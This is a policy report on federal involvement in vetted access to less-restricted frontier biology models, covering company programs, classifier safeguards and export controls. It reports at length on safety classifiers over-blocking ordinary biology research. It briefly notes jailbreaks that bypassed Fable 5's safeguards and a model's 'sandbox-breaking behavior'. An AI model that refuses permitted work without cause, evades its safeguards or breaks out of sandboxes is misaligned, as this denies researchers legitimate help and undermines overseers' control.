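# Should the US government shape wider access to less-restricted frontier AI models for the life sciences?

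## Less-restricted biology models and the choice before the government

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In biology, they can analyse data, suggest hypotheses, design molecules and plan experiments, and drug companies and university laboratories want them for all of these tasks. Some of this help would also be useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Developers therefore build in safeguards, such as refusals, filters and monitoring, to stop the models from giving dangerous help. These safeguards also restrict a lot of ordinary science.

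Developers have so far responded with access programs, in which they vet scientists, let the approved ones use a model with fewer biology blocks, and supervise what they do with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run one, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report of September 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it developed its program in partnership with the US government. Federal officials thus already have some role, and the dispute is over how large it should be.

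### Dual-use research

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose methods or results someone could also use to cause serious harm. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so they need to know how to keep a virus alive and produce more of it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a common medicine for high blood pressure that came out of work in which scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind an antidote or a vaccine.

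The subject of a question reveals very little about the intent of the person asking it. A vaccine developer and an attacker might type the same sentence, and a skilled attacker will disguise the request as routine research. Anthropic takes this threat seriously partly because the US intelligence agencies judged in their 2026 threat assessment that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. A filter that has only the text must either refuse both the developer and the attacker or help both. Information about the person's employer, laboratory, project and biosafety arrangements would distinguish them, and access programs exist to collect it.

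David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have not reached a consensus on how much risk the models add. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND pointed out that nobody can run the decisive test, because it would mean letting someone build a weapon.

### What happens to a biology request

Anthropic has described its own system in the most detail. A separate, smaller program called a classifier reads the requests sent to Claude Fable 5, the frontier model that Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, and the model's answers, and blocks those it flags as dangerous. When it blocks something, Claude Opus 5, a weaker model with less biological ability, answers the question instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

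Opus has its own safeguards, so a truly dangerous question faces a second barrier there. Some requests are refused outright. According to the AI vendor IntuitionLabs, when developers call the model from their own software, a refused request returns a technically successful response with a code for why the model stopped. A laboratory's automated pipeline would have to check for that code, or it could process a refusal as a result.

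Everything depends on where the classifier draws its line. Anthropic sorts biology requests into four bands:

- clearly benign requests, which go through
- requests that are very likely benign but sit close to the line, which the company calls its safety margin
- dual-use requests
- clearly harmful requests

The last two trigger the classifier, as does anything in the safety margin. Within that margin, Anthropic deliberately accepts false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks by mistake. It has to weigh them against dangerous requests that the classifier misses and against jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get around the classifier.

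When Fable 5 came out, the margin was so wide that the classifier fired on almost any biology question. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic said in its defence that it would otherwise have had to hold the whole model back for weeks or months, including from people with no interest in biology. In August, the company rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests.

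That figure is easy to misread, because the questions that now go through are mostly from patients, students and doctors asking about lab results, symptoms, coursework and clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus, so the August update changed rather little for working virologists. Anthropic conceded that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

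The fallback to Opus 5 gives researchers a measurably weaker model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 (the September successor to Fable 5) scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of how well AI agents carry out scientific research tasks. Anthropic is reporting on its own products, and the benchmark is not specific to biology. The gap between the two models may be wider than the difference in their scores, because Opus 5 completed any biology task that tripped the safeguards during Fable 5.1's run.

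### The same model with fewer blocks

A less-restricted model is a frontier model that a developer offers to approved users with some or all of its biology safeguards removed. It is usually the same model that the public uses. Anthropic sells its newest system as Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and as Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, and describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". On a coding benchmark, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The company thinks its safeguards probably lowered Fable's results, and little else could explain the gap, since the underlying model is the same.

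Less-restricted models still block some requests. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers vetted institutions a version that gives more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still refuses anything associated with weaponization. Anthropic likewise loosens only the safeguards that interfere with professional life-science research.

The less-restricted model already exists, so another hundred laboratories could use it without anyone training a new one. Wider access would require checking who the users are, monitoring what they do, and bearing the consequences of a mistake. If the government wanted more scientists to have these models, it could do a lot without building anything, by making the checks easier or more trustworthy.

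### Permission, money and the models outside the gate

An access grant permits a named team or project to use a less-restricted model. It does not include money or free usage. Developers also give away usage, often to the same kinds of laboratories, so access grants and free usage are easy to confuse.

When Anthropic launched its AI for Science program in May 2025, it offered researchers free credits for using its models, with a particular focus on biology. In August 2026 it added 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists at academic and nonprofit institutions and offered credits of up to $50,000 per project. In October it announced partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups (*AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions*, 2026). None of these offers lifts the block on biology questions, and Anthropic said in August that researchers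 in biology and chemistry would stay on Opus-class models for now. A university laboratory can therefore hold $50,000 in credits and still have its virology questions sent to the weaker model, while a drug company with an access grant gets the stronger model and pays for every use. A federal program that only handed out credits would help with the university's bills but leave the block in place.

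Granting access also assumes that someone can withhold it. The models described so far are hosted, meaning that they run on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can screen every request with a classifier, keep records, and cut off a user. A government can also restrict access to hosted models. In June 2026, US export controls interrupted worldwide access to Fable 5. Turner, writing for the technology outlet DIGIT, reported that Anthropic was preparing to restore access after the government had lifted the controls.

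By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, including by removing its safeguards. Once people have copies, neither the developer nor a government can recall them.

Many of the specialized models that biologists use are open in this way. Biological design tools learn from DNA sequences, protein structures and similar data, and they produce designs, whereas general models produce mostly text. Evo 2, one of the best known, works on genomes. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs yielded working phages that killed *E. coli*. The article also notes that a relatively small model can do such work if it is trained on the right biological data, so model size is a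 poor guide to what a model can do in biology.

The two kinds of model increasingly work together. Claude Science, a research workbench that Anthropic launched in June 2026, lets scientists ask questions in plain language and have Claude run Evo 2 and protein-structure tools to answer them. In a protein-design test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source design tools and sent the results to outside laboratories for checking. The hosted model supplies the planning and know-how, and the open tool supplies the design. Access rules affect the planning and know-how, but they won't stop a skilled user from running the design tool without a frontier model.

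### How the programs came about

The main steps took a little over a year:

- July 2025: OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates software on a user's behalf, and rated it "High" for biological and chemical capability on the company's own risk scale. The rating was a precaution. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on the stricter safeguards anyway.
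- April 2026: OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research.
- June 2026: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a much smaller group. HLTH (2026), a health-technology outlet, reported that Mythos 5 had the same underlying architecture with some safeguards relaxed, and that only selected biology researchers and members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity program, could use it.
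- September 2026: Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and presented its Life Sciences Verification Program as the route to Mythos for biologists. It had enrolled the first participants by late August. At the September launch only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to admit more users at home and abroad.

### Three decisions for the government

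A government that wants to shape access can decide who is eligible, pay for or arrange access, and oversee what approved users do. It can do any one of these without the others more easily than the public argument suggests.

Developers largely decide who is eligible today. OpenAI considers only select institutions that already have a service agreement with it, and reviews their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. The Irish Times reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested relying on the procedures that drug companies already follow when they handle dangerous material. The government's role in Anthropic's program is less clear. In its August and September announcements, the company credited the enrolment of its first participants to a partnership with the US government, but it did not name an agency or explain whether officials chose the participants,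 advised on the criteria or merely raised no objection.

The British government, for example, is funding a new AI Biosecurity Lab and arranging for AI companies to support it. The lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind will look to provide trusted access to its Gemini models, according to Hindustan Times. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A government can back a lab like this without deciding who else may use the models.

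Oversight gets the least attention of these jobs and may be the hardest. OpenAI says it will keep monitoring approved users closely for abuse, but a developer can see only their exchanges with the model, not their laboratory work. A university's biosafety staff can see the laboratory work but not the exchanges. Someone would have to combine the two kinds of information, and it is not obvious that a company is the right body to do it.

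The main positions differ over how much of this work the government should do. Those who would keep the government out want developers to choose and supervise their own users, partly because they fear that the law might one day require blocks as broad as those on Fable 5 at its launch. Cremieux voiced this fear in June in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*. Supporters of a federal program want the government to widen access by helping to vet qualified scientists and by paying for use where laboratories cannot, while leaving developers free to say no. Advocates of binding control want the government to have the legal power to decide who may use a less-restricted model and on what conditions, and to withdraw permission from users who break those conditions.

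## How the companies' access programs work

Anthropic opened Mythos, its less-restricted model, to biologists in stages during the autumn of 2026. In early September, R&D World reported that selected US organizations were getting access by invitation, and IntuitionLabs also described the program as invite-only. Anthropic published a separate announcement of the Life Sciences Verification Program on September 17. By the next day, organizations could fill in an online form, *Claude Mythos access*, but Anthropic promised only to send more information to those that might be eligible. By November, life-science researchers could apply for access themselves, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the newest version.

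OpenAI offers biologists several overlapping routes to access. Some lead to its general models and others to GPT-Rosalind, which it built for life-science research. Both companies vet applicants and monitor them after approval, but they differ in how long permission lasts and how much they rely on the user's institution to catch misuse.

### Anthropic's two grants

An approved laboratory moves from Fable to Mythos, and its research questions no longer go to the weaker Opus 5. Only the life-science safeguards change. Anthropic said in September that participants would get safeguards designed for professional research and development, "while all other safeguards remain in place". A genomics group that also wanted to use Mythos to attack its own software in a security test would have to apply separately to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

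There are two kinds of access grant. Standard Use reportedly covers a whole team for a year. High-risk Use reportedly removes the life-science safeguards but covers only one project for six months. That narrower scope lets a reviewer examine the work in detail. Federal officials reportedly review High-risk Use of Mythos, so Anthropic is not the only gatekeeper there. If only High-risk Use removes those safeguards, a team with Standard Use should still expect some of its biology questions to be blocked.

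The rules on who may apply have loosened, but it is unclear how much. In September, only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic no longer mentions that limit on its November page, but it doesn't say that foreign laboratories are eligible. It is also unclear whether a scientist can apply without an institution. Anthropic offered Mythos to "vetted individuals and organizations" in September, and on its November page it refers to vetted life scientists in one place and vetted organizations in others.

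Anthropic also does not make clear which models each life-sciences grant covers. For cybersecurity, it says approved teams can use Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and future models with fewer blocks. For the life sciences, it offers Mythos 5.2 and "advanced capabilities", but does not say whether the model comes with Standard Use, High-risk Use or both.

Anthropic's test results suggest that lifting the blocks on an ordinary model such as Opus 5.5 could give some scientists most of what they want. The company tested how well its models design new proteins that bind to a chosen target, an early step in making many drugs. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, and Mythos 5.1, the model Anthropic was giving its vetted users in September, scored 79.1%. These are the company's own results on a single task, and the gap between Opus and Mythos could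 be wider in virology or toxicology.

Price is not much of a barrier compared with the public models. For Mythos 5.2, its less-restricted model, Anthropic charges from $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and from $40 per million output tokens. Those starting prices are a fifth lower than the $10 and $50 it charged for the public model, Fable 5.1, when that came out in September.

### Monitoring and the end of a grant

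By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. A laboratory with unpublished results, or with data from an industrial partner, may not want that. Anthropic is building an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers store the prompts and answers on infrastructure they control and automated monitoring runs there. Until that system is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic will retain none of their data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic does not mention the same exception for life scientists.

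Anthropic explained in September that, under the new system, the customer will also do any human review itself by default. If the monitoring flagged a chemist at a drug company, a colleague would normally be the first person to look at the exchange. The colleague would understand the project much better than anyone at Anthropic, but might be slow to suspect a friend or reluctant to report something embarrassing to an outside company.

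If the reported terms are right, a High-risk grant expires after six months and a Standard grant after a year, and the laboratory then needs a new decision. Regular expiry is useful as a safety measure because projects change and people leave, and someone has to review the grant again even when nobody has reported a problem.

A laboratory can also lose access halfway through an experiment, even if it has broken no rules. Anthropic can cut off an account, and US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, as they did Fable 5. Anthropic later restored access for a set of US organizations after the government approved it.

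Meanwhile, the public model has become a little more useful to biologists. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that, in Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. It still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5. The 40% figure can't simply be added to the 85% reduction from August, which Anthropic measured on elementary biology and medical questions. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but the number of blocks can't show whether this is true because it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests get through.

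How much a scientist loses by staying with Fable depends heavily on the field. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. A scientist whose work resembled the whole test would gain less than a percentage point from an access grant, but a virologist, most of whose questions trip the classifier, could gain a great deal.

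### OpenAI's routes to its general models

OpenAI's Special Access Program loosens the blocks on dual-use questions but not on weaponization. The program has no public application form, so an institution that already has a service agreement with OpenAI asks its account representative for one. OpenAI calls this a conservative approach and admits that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for legitimate researchers.

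Trusted Access for Biology Research is open to more applicants. It covers OpenAI's general-purpose models, which the company calls "mainline" models. An organization without a signed agreement can apply, because OpenAI's standard services agreement then governs its use. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* contains the application form and contract terms, which show how an application works from start to finish.

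Applicants have to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to act for the organization. The research also has to fit the institution's mission. A vaccine institute that wants to study viruses will pass easily, but a marketing firm that wants to do the same should not. This test is crude, but it uses information that a classifier lacks when it evaluates a single question. The requirements also exclude anyone working alone, however skilled or well-meaning.

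The applicant then describes its work. OpenAI lists many acceptable uses, including vaccine and diagnostic development, genomics, public-health work, regulatory compliance and supervised teaching, but a customer may use the program only for the activities in its own approved application. The customer must notify OpenAI if the information it provided changes materially. Giving false information or failing to report a change is a material breach of the contract.

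Much of the remaining paperwork concerns insiders, meaning people who already have legitimate access and misuse it. OpenAI asks the organization to vouch for several arrangements:

- misconduct policies and a way to report concerns, such as an anonymous channel
- basic controls on insiders, for example periodic reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate
- a named person who is responsible for insider threats and for overseeing use of the program

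The organization also has to tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected or actual unauthorized access, misuse or breach of the terms. OpenAI can ask for further documents before approval and throughout the access period. But the arrangement depends a lot on the organization's honesty and competence. A badly run laboratory may sincerely attest to controls that don't work, and it can't report misuse it hasn't noticed.

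OpenAI sets no fixed end date for access. It can suspend or terminate access at its sole discretion and without a refund, or add new conditions for keeping it. This lets the company act fast if it suspects that someone is working on a weapon, when waiting for a hearing would be reckless. But the terms contain no appeal procedure, so a laboratory that OpenAI wrongly suspects has no formal way to get the decision reviewed. OpenAI can also change the terms by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the program.

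OpenAI's terms could deter small institutions by making customers liable for misuse of their accounts. If someone uses the approved login details in violation of the terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties, including reasonable legal fees. On a plain reading, this applies even if the login details were stolen. A large drug company can bear the cost or insure against it, but a start-up with twelve employees may find it harder to accept the clause. OpenAI exempts government bodies that cannot legally accept it.

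OpenAI does not explain in either document how Trusted Access relates to the older Special Access Program. An institution that qualifies for both would have to ask which one gives it more access.

### GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense

Anthropic gives vetted biologists its public model with fewer blocks. OpenAI does this too, and it directs organizations that want its "most bio-capable models" to GPT-Rosalind, a separate model built for biology.

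OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a sponsorship scheme on top of this. The company offers to pay for access to GPT-Rosalind, and to help with launches, for trusted developers building defenses against biological threats. Such work includes modeling epidemics, detecting outbreaks early and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Academic groups, nonprofits, government-affiliated teams and mission-driven companies anywhere in the world can apply if their project has a clear public benefit. Rosalind Biodefense is unusual among the programs here because it both grants access and pays for it.

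Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants, builds software that helps DNA suppliers spot dangerous orders by assessing what a sequence would do. This kind of screening is supposed to catch not only known pathogens but also new designs, which will matter more as biological design tools improve.

OpenAI is also giving GPT-Rosalind to select US government bodies and allied partners with approved public-health or biodefense missions. It is working with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal laboratory that combines AI, simulation and laboratory tests to design medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use the model to screen mutant enzymes faster. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which is also getting access, wants to shorten vaccine development for epidemic threats to 100 days. At the time of the announcement,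 these partners were describing plans, so their participation shows demand for the model but does not yet show any benefit from it.

In these arrangements the government uses the less-restricted model itself, while in Anthropic's program it helps enroll other users. A federal agency could reasonably take either role, but one that depends on a company's model for its own research may find it awkward to police that company's access decisions.

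### The programs side by side

Google DeepMind also runs an access program, but the table covers only Anthropic and OpenAI. "Reported" marks terms of Anthropic's grants that are taken from secondary reports, and "not stated" means that the point is unclear from the company pages named in this section.

| | Anthropic: Standard Use | Anthropic: High-risk Use | OpenAI: Special Access | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology | OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense |
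|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Vetted organizations; covers a team (reported) | Vetted organizations; covers one project (reported) | Select institutions with a service agreement | Organizations whose mission fits the research | Frontier life-science organizations; biodefense developers worldwide; select US and allied government bodies |
| Models | Program offers Mythos 5.2; models per grant not stated | Program offers Mythos 5.2; models per grant not stated | Not stated | Mainline models | GPT-Rosalind |
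| Safeguards lifted | Probably some life-science safeguards | Life-science safeguards (reported) | More detail in dual-use areas; weaponization stays blocked | Not stated | Not stated |
| Monitoring | 30-day data retention for Mythos by default | 30-day data retention for Mythos by default | OpenAI monitors for abuse | Named overseer at the customer; incident notice within 24 hours | Not stated |
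| Renewal | After one year (reported) | After six months (reported) | Not stated | No fixed term; OpenAI can request new documents | Not stated |
| Appeal | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None in the terms | Not stated |

### A university vaccine laboratory

A hypothetical university laboratory has ten scientists developing a live vaccine against a respiratory virus. Most of their questions are about sequencing data, trial statistics and the design of viral proteins that might provoke a good immune response. One project is more sensitive because the team has to grow a weakened form of the virus efficiently to produce enough doses, and some advice on how to do this could also help someone grow a dangerous one.

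The public Fable 5.2 would probably answer the laboratory's statistics questions and send most of its virology questions to Opus 5. The head of the laboratory might apply for Anthropic's free research credits. Anthropic screens those applications for biosecurity, among other things, to make sure the research could not enable harm. But it also tells applicants that it can't give them nonpublic models, because it has to keep a free, high-volume program sustainable. The laboratory could therefore pass a biosecurity check at Anthropic and still have its virology questions blocked.

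The laboratory would have to apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program as well. Standard Use seems to suit most of the work, since one grant would cover all ten scientists for a year. They could use it for the sequencing data and probably for the protein design. Questions about growing the virus might still be blocked, and the laboratory could find out only by trying.

If they did, the team could seek High-risk Use for the growth project alone. The other scientists would stay on Standard Use, and the laboratory would have to keep the two kinds of work apart. A three-year vaccine project would need three Standard grants in a row, and six High-risk grants if the growth project lasted as long. Each renewal could catch a problem, but it could also stall the work while the team waits for an answer. If two scientists each spent a week on every High-risk application, they would lose twelve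 working weeks between them over the three years.

If each of the laboratory's ten scientists sends Mythos 5.2 ten million input tokens a month and gets back one million, the laboratory uses 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. At the starting prices, the input costs $800 and the output $400, for a total of $1,200 a month. Agents that reread long files all day could push the bill far higher. A funded vaccine group can easily pay $1,200 a month, but it might have more trouble getting its industrial partner to let Anthropic hold confidential data for 30 days.

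OpenAI's Trusted Access would in principle suit the same laboratory well, because its acceptable uses include vaccine development. The head of the laboratory probably can't sign alone, since the applicant needs authority to bind the university and must obtain all internal approvals. The university's lawyers would review the liability clause. The government exemption might cover a public university but not a private one. Someone would also have to oversee access and watch for insider threats, and in a group of ten that person may well share an office with the people being monitored.

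Once approved, the laboratory would not need to renew its access each year. But if the team switched to a different virus in the second year, it would have to tell OpenAI, because the original application would no longer describe the work. The general model might still refuse the questions about growth. OpenAI does not specify in its terms which safeguards Trusted Access lifts.

The laboratory could then try the Special Access Program, if the university has a service agreement, or ask for GPT-Rosalind. Whether OpenAI would pay for GPT-Rosalind through Rosalind Biodefense depends on the virus. A vaccine against a likely pandemic threat fits the scheme's purpose, but one against a mild seasonal infection would be harder to defend as biodefense. CEPI funding would probably help the laboratory's case, though OpenAI has given access to CEPI itself, not to every group it supports.

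A cautious laboratory would apply to both companies, in case one refuses access or later withdraws it. It would have to describe the same virus, staff and biosafety arrangements to each company, and each would judge the answers by its own standards. A single check that both companies accepted would spare the laboratory some of that work, and a government agency is one of the few bodies that could plausibly provide it.

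## What the US government already does and what the law allows

The US government influences access to less-restricted biology models mostly through informal cooperation with the developers. Congress wrote the government's legal powers in this area mainly for other purposes, such as controlling exports, supplying the military and keeping dangerous pathogens secure. These powers work much better for stopping access than for widening it. The Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic in June 2026.

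### What "partnership" means in Anthropic's program

Anthropic has not explained the partnership behind its biology program. Besides the name of the agency, several basic facts are missing from its August and September announcements and from its November product page:

- whether officials see the whole application, including the biosafety arrangements, or only the applicant's name
- whether Anthropic may approve an applicant to whom officials object
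- how long a federal review takes, and whether a rejected laboratory can appeal

On its late-November page for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic does not mention the reported federal review of High-risk Use. In December 2026, a laboratory planning a High-risk application can't tell from that page whether the review is operating, who conducts it or what would satisfy the reviewers.

The Commerce Department is the most likely partner. It restricted Anthropic's models in June and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. A serious review of a virology project would probably also need the Department of Health and Human Services or the Department of Agriculture, because they inspect pathogen laboratories and Commerce does not. This is a guess based on the agencies' ordinary duties, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

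Even without a formal veto, officials may influence which users a company enrolls. A company whose two best models went offline after a government order in June has strong reasons not to enroll a user over an official's objection.

### The June suspension

On June 12, within days of Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the approved users of Mythos 5. It had presumably checked those users' organizations, but those checks would not have established the citizenship of every employee who was logged in.

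The government acted over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic later said these followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* reports that the government itself found a jailbreak. The two accounts may describe the same technique. Either way, biologists lost access to the models because of a weakness in cybersecurity safeguards rather than biological ones.

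Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned while the public version was still offline. On June 26, Anthropic announced that the government had cleared it for a "set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure" (MLex, *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations*, 2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions but said it was unclear which ones. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes some sense, because the government could approve a list of known organizations but not the general public. A university biology laboratory, however, might not have qualified as a critical-infrastructure operator.

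The suspension of Fable 5 lasted about 18 days. By the end of it, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported on July 3 that both models were available again. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US organizations. Mythos 5.1 had a similar limit in September, but it is unclear whether the government required that one too or Anthropic chose it.

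The order also hurt the government's own work. According to GovCon Wire, citing Nextgov/FCW, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, which the agency had been using in authorized tests of its internal networks. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, a critic named Gloster warned that blunt restrictions could slow the repair of software flaws and push people towards less transparent workarounds. An anonymous legal expert told the same outlet that the episode put voluntary cooperation at risk. The administration had made such cooperation a goal of an executive order that same month. A developer has less reason to submit its next model if it thinks the government's tests are inaccurate and expects to lose its product because of them.

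Fortune (2026) reported that, at the administration's request, OpenAI would first preview GPT-5.6 to selected partners approved by the government, then release it more widely in the following weeks. In June, therefore, federal officials had a say in who could use new models from two companies. Commerce gave Anthropic an order, while OpenAI agreed to a request. The effect on customers waiting for access may have been similar, but a company can legally decline a request.

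### The joint review in Anthropic's cyber program

Anthropic is more open about the government's role in cybersecurity access. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, which the company introduced on October 6. Defense Access covers work such as investigating attacks and analysing malware. Red Team Access covers authorized attacks on an organization's systems. Specialized Access covers the riskiest tests, such as those on power grids, flight operating systems and bank transfer networks. Anthropic says it reviews every application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government".

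An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it is authorized to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. It must also attest to security controls that include background checks, managed devices and restrictions on outgoing network traffic. At most 25 people in the organization can use the grant. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks. It sets no target for Specialized Access and gives the joint review as the reason.

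An organization that qualifies for a lower tier can use that tier while it waits, which reduces the harm of a slow review. A rejected applicant keeps any lower tier it has and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Anthropic does not name the agency or explain what happens if the company and the officials disagree.

Biologists would benefit from the same amount of detail. The vaccine laboratory from the previous section could prepare a much better application for High-risk Use if it knew what evidence the reviewers wanted and could keep Standard Use while it applied. Delays would also harm the laboratory more than they harm a security team, because High-risk grants reportedly last only six months. If the laboratory waited eight weeks for each grant and could not apply early, it would spend nearly a quarter of its time without the model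 it needs.

The joint review is weak evidence about what happens in the life sciences. It shows that Anthropic and the government can examine individual applications together, and that they reserve this for a small, dangerous category. Officials who know about power grids are unlikely to be able to judge an experiment on viral growth.

### Testing, pledges and the White House Accord

CAISI's main job is to test models under agreements with their developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI cannot license a model or forbid its release. Anthropic says its work with CAISI and the British AI Security Institute has helped strengthen its safeguards, and argues that such partnerships work best when the technical teams cooperate closely.

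This testing affects biologists indirectly. If outside experts repeatedly fail to break a classifier, the developer can more easily defend a narrower safety margin, which blocks fewer harmless questions. If the experts succeed, the developer may widen the margin again. CAISI's testing does not establish whether a particular laboratory should be granted access, and the public cannot see how much of the testing concerns biology. Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess risks such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

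The Genesis Mission is the Energy Department's program to speed up science with AI, using federal data, supercomputers and the national laboratories. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. On October 8, 2026, 11 firms committed $2.4 billion to it. Such commitments can give federal scientists better tools and more credits, but a national laboratory would still need an access grant to ask Mythos about virology.

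An earlier project with the Energy Department may be a more useful model for biology. Anthropic developed a classifier for nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that looks after the US nuclear arsenal. Government experts know which nuclear questions are dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret. The government could likewise help developers distinguish dangerous biology questions from harmless ones more accurately. That would help every user of the public model without anyone having to vet them.

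On September 29, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which concerns how the companies govern themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is not legally enforceable. An auditor could in principle check whether a company follows its own access rules, but this would not make the rules looser or stricter.

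| Arrangement | Binding or voluntary | Effect on biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Federal role in Anthropic's biology program | Apparently voluntary; terms not public | Approved users get fewer blocks |
| Joint review of Specialized Access | A condition of Anthropic's own program | None; it covers cybersecurity |
| CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary | Lifts none; can show whether they hold |
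| Government-approved preview of GPT-5.6 | Voluntary; followed a government request | None reported |
| Genesis Mission commitments | Voluntary | None by themselves; supply tools and credits |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None |
| Commerce directive of June 12 | Binding | Lifted none; led Anthropic to withdraw both models |

### Export controls and foreign scientists

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technical information abroad. If a company in Boston shows controlled technical information to a visiting scientist from India, Commerce also treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status do not normally count as foreign for this purpose.

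The deemed-export rule would be very disruptive in American biology, which employs many scientists on temporary visas. If Commerce applied it to Mythos and four of the ten people in the vaccine laboratory held such visas, the laboratory would have to get licenses for those four or keep them from using the model. The exemption for fundamental research might not help, because it mainly protects results that scientists intend to publish and does not clearly cover a company's proprietary model that they use in their research.

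The act's reach is less certain when the model is hosted. Sending a model's files to a foreign laboratory would look like an ordinary export of software. But a foreign scientist who types a question into a hosted model receives only the answer, not the files, and Commerce has traditionally treated remote use of a computer differently from a transfer of software. An answer might still count as controlled information if it explained how to produce a listed pathogen and was not already public. Commerce's June directive went well beyond such answers, because it covered access to the models as a whole.

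Export controls also don't cover a purely domestic attacker, because an American citizen working in the United States can use a model without exporting anything. Commerce can widen access only by removing its own restrictions or granting licenses. It can't use export control law to make Anthropic accept a foreign laboratory that the company has rejected.

The act gives companies few ways to challenge decisions made under it. Congress exempted most of these decisions from the usual federal rulemaking procedures and the usual kind of court review, although constitutional claims remain possible. This helps officials move quickly when they see a serious threat, but it also means a mistaken order can stay in force for weeks while the company tries to persuade the department that issued it to reverse it.

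### Conditions on research money

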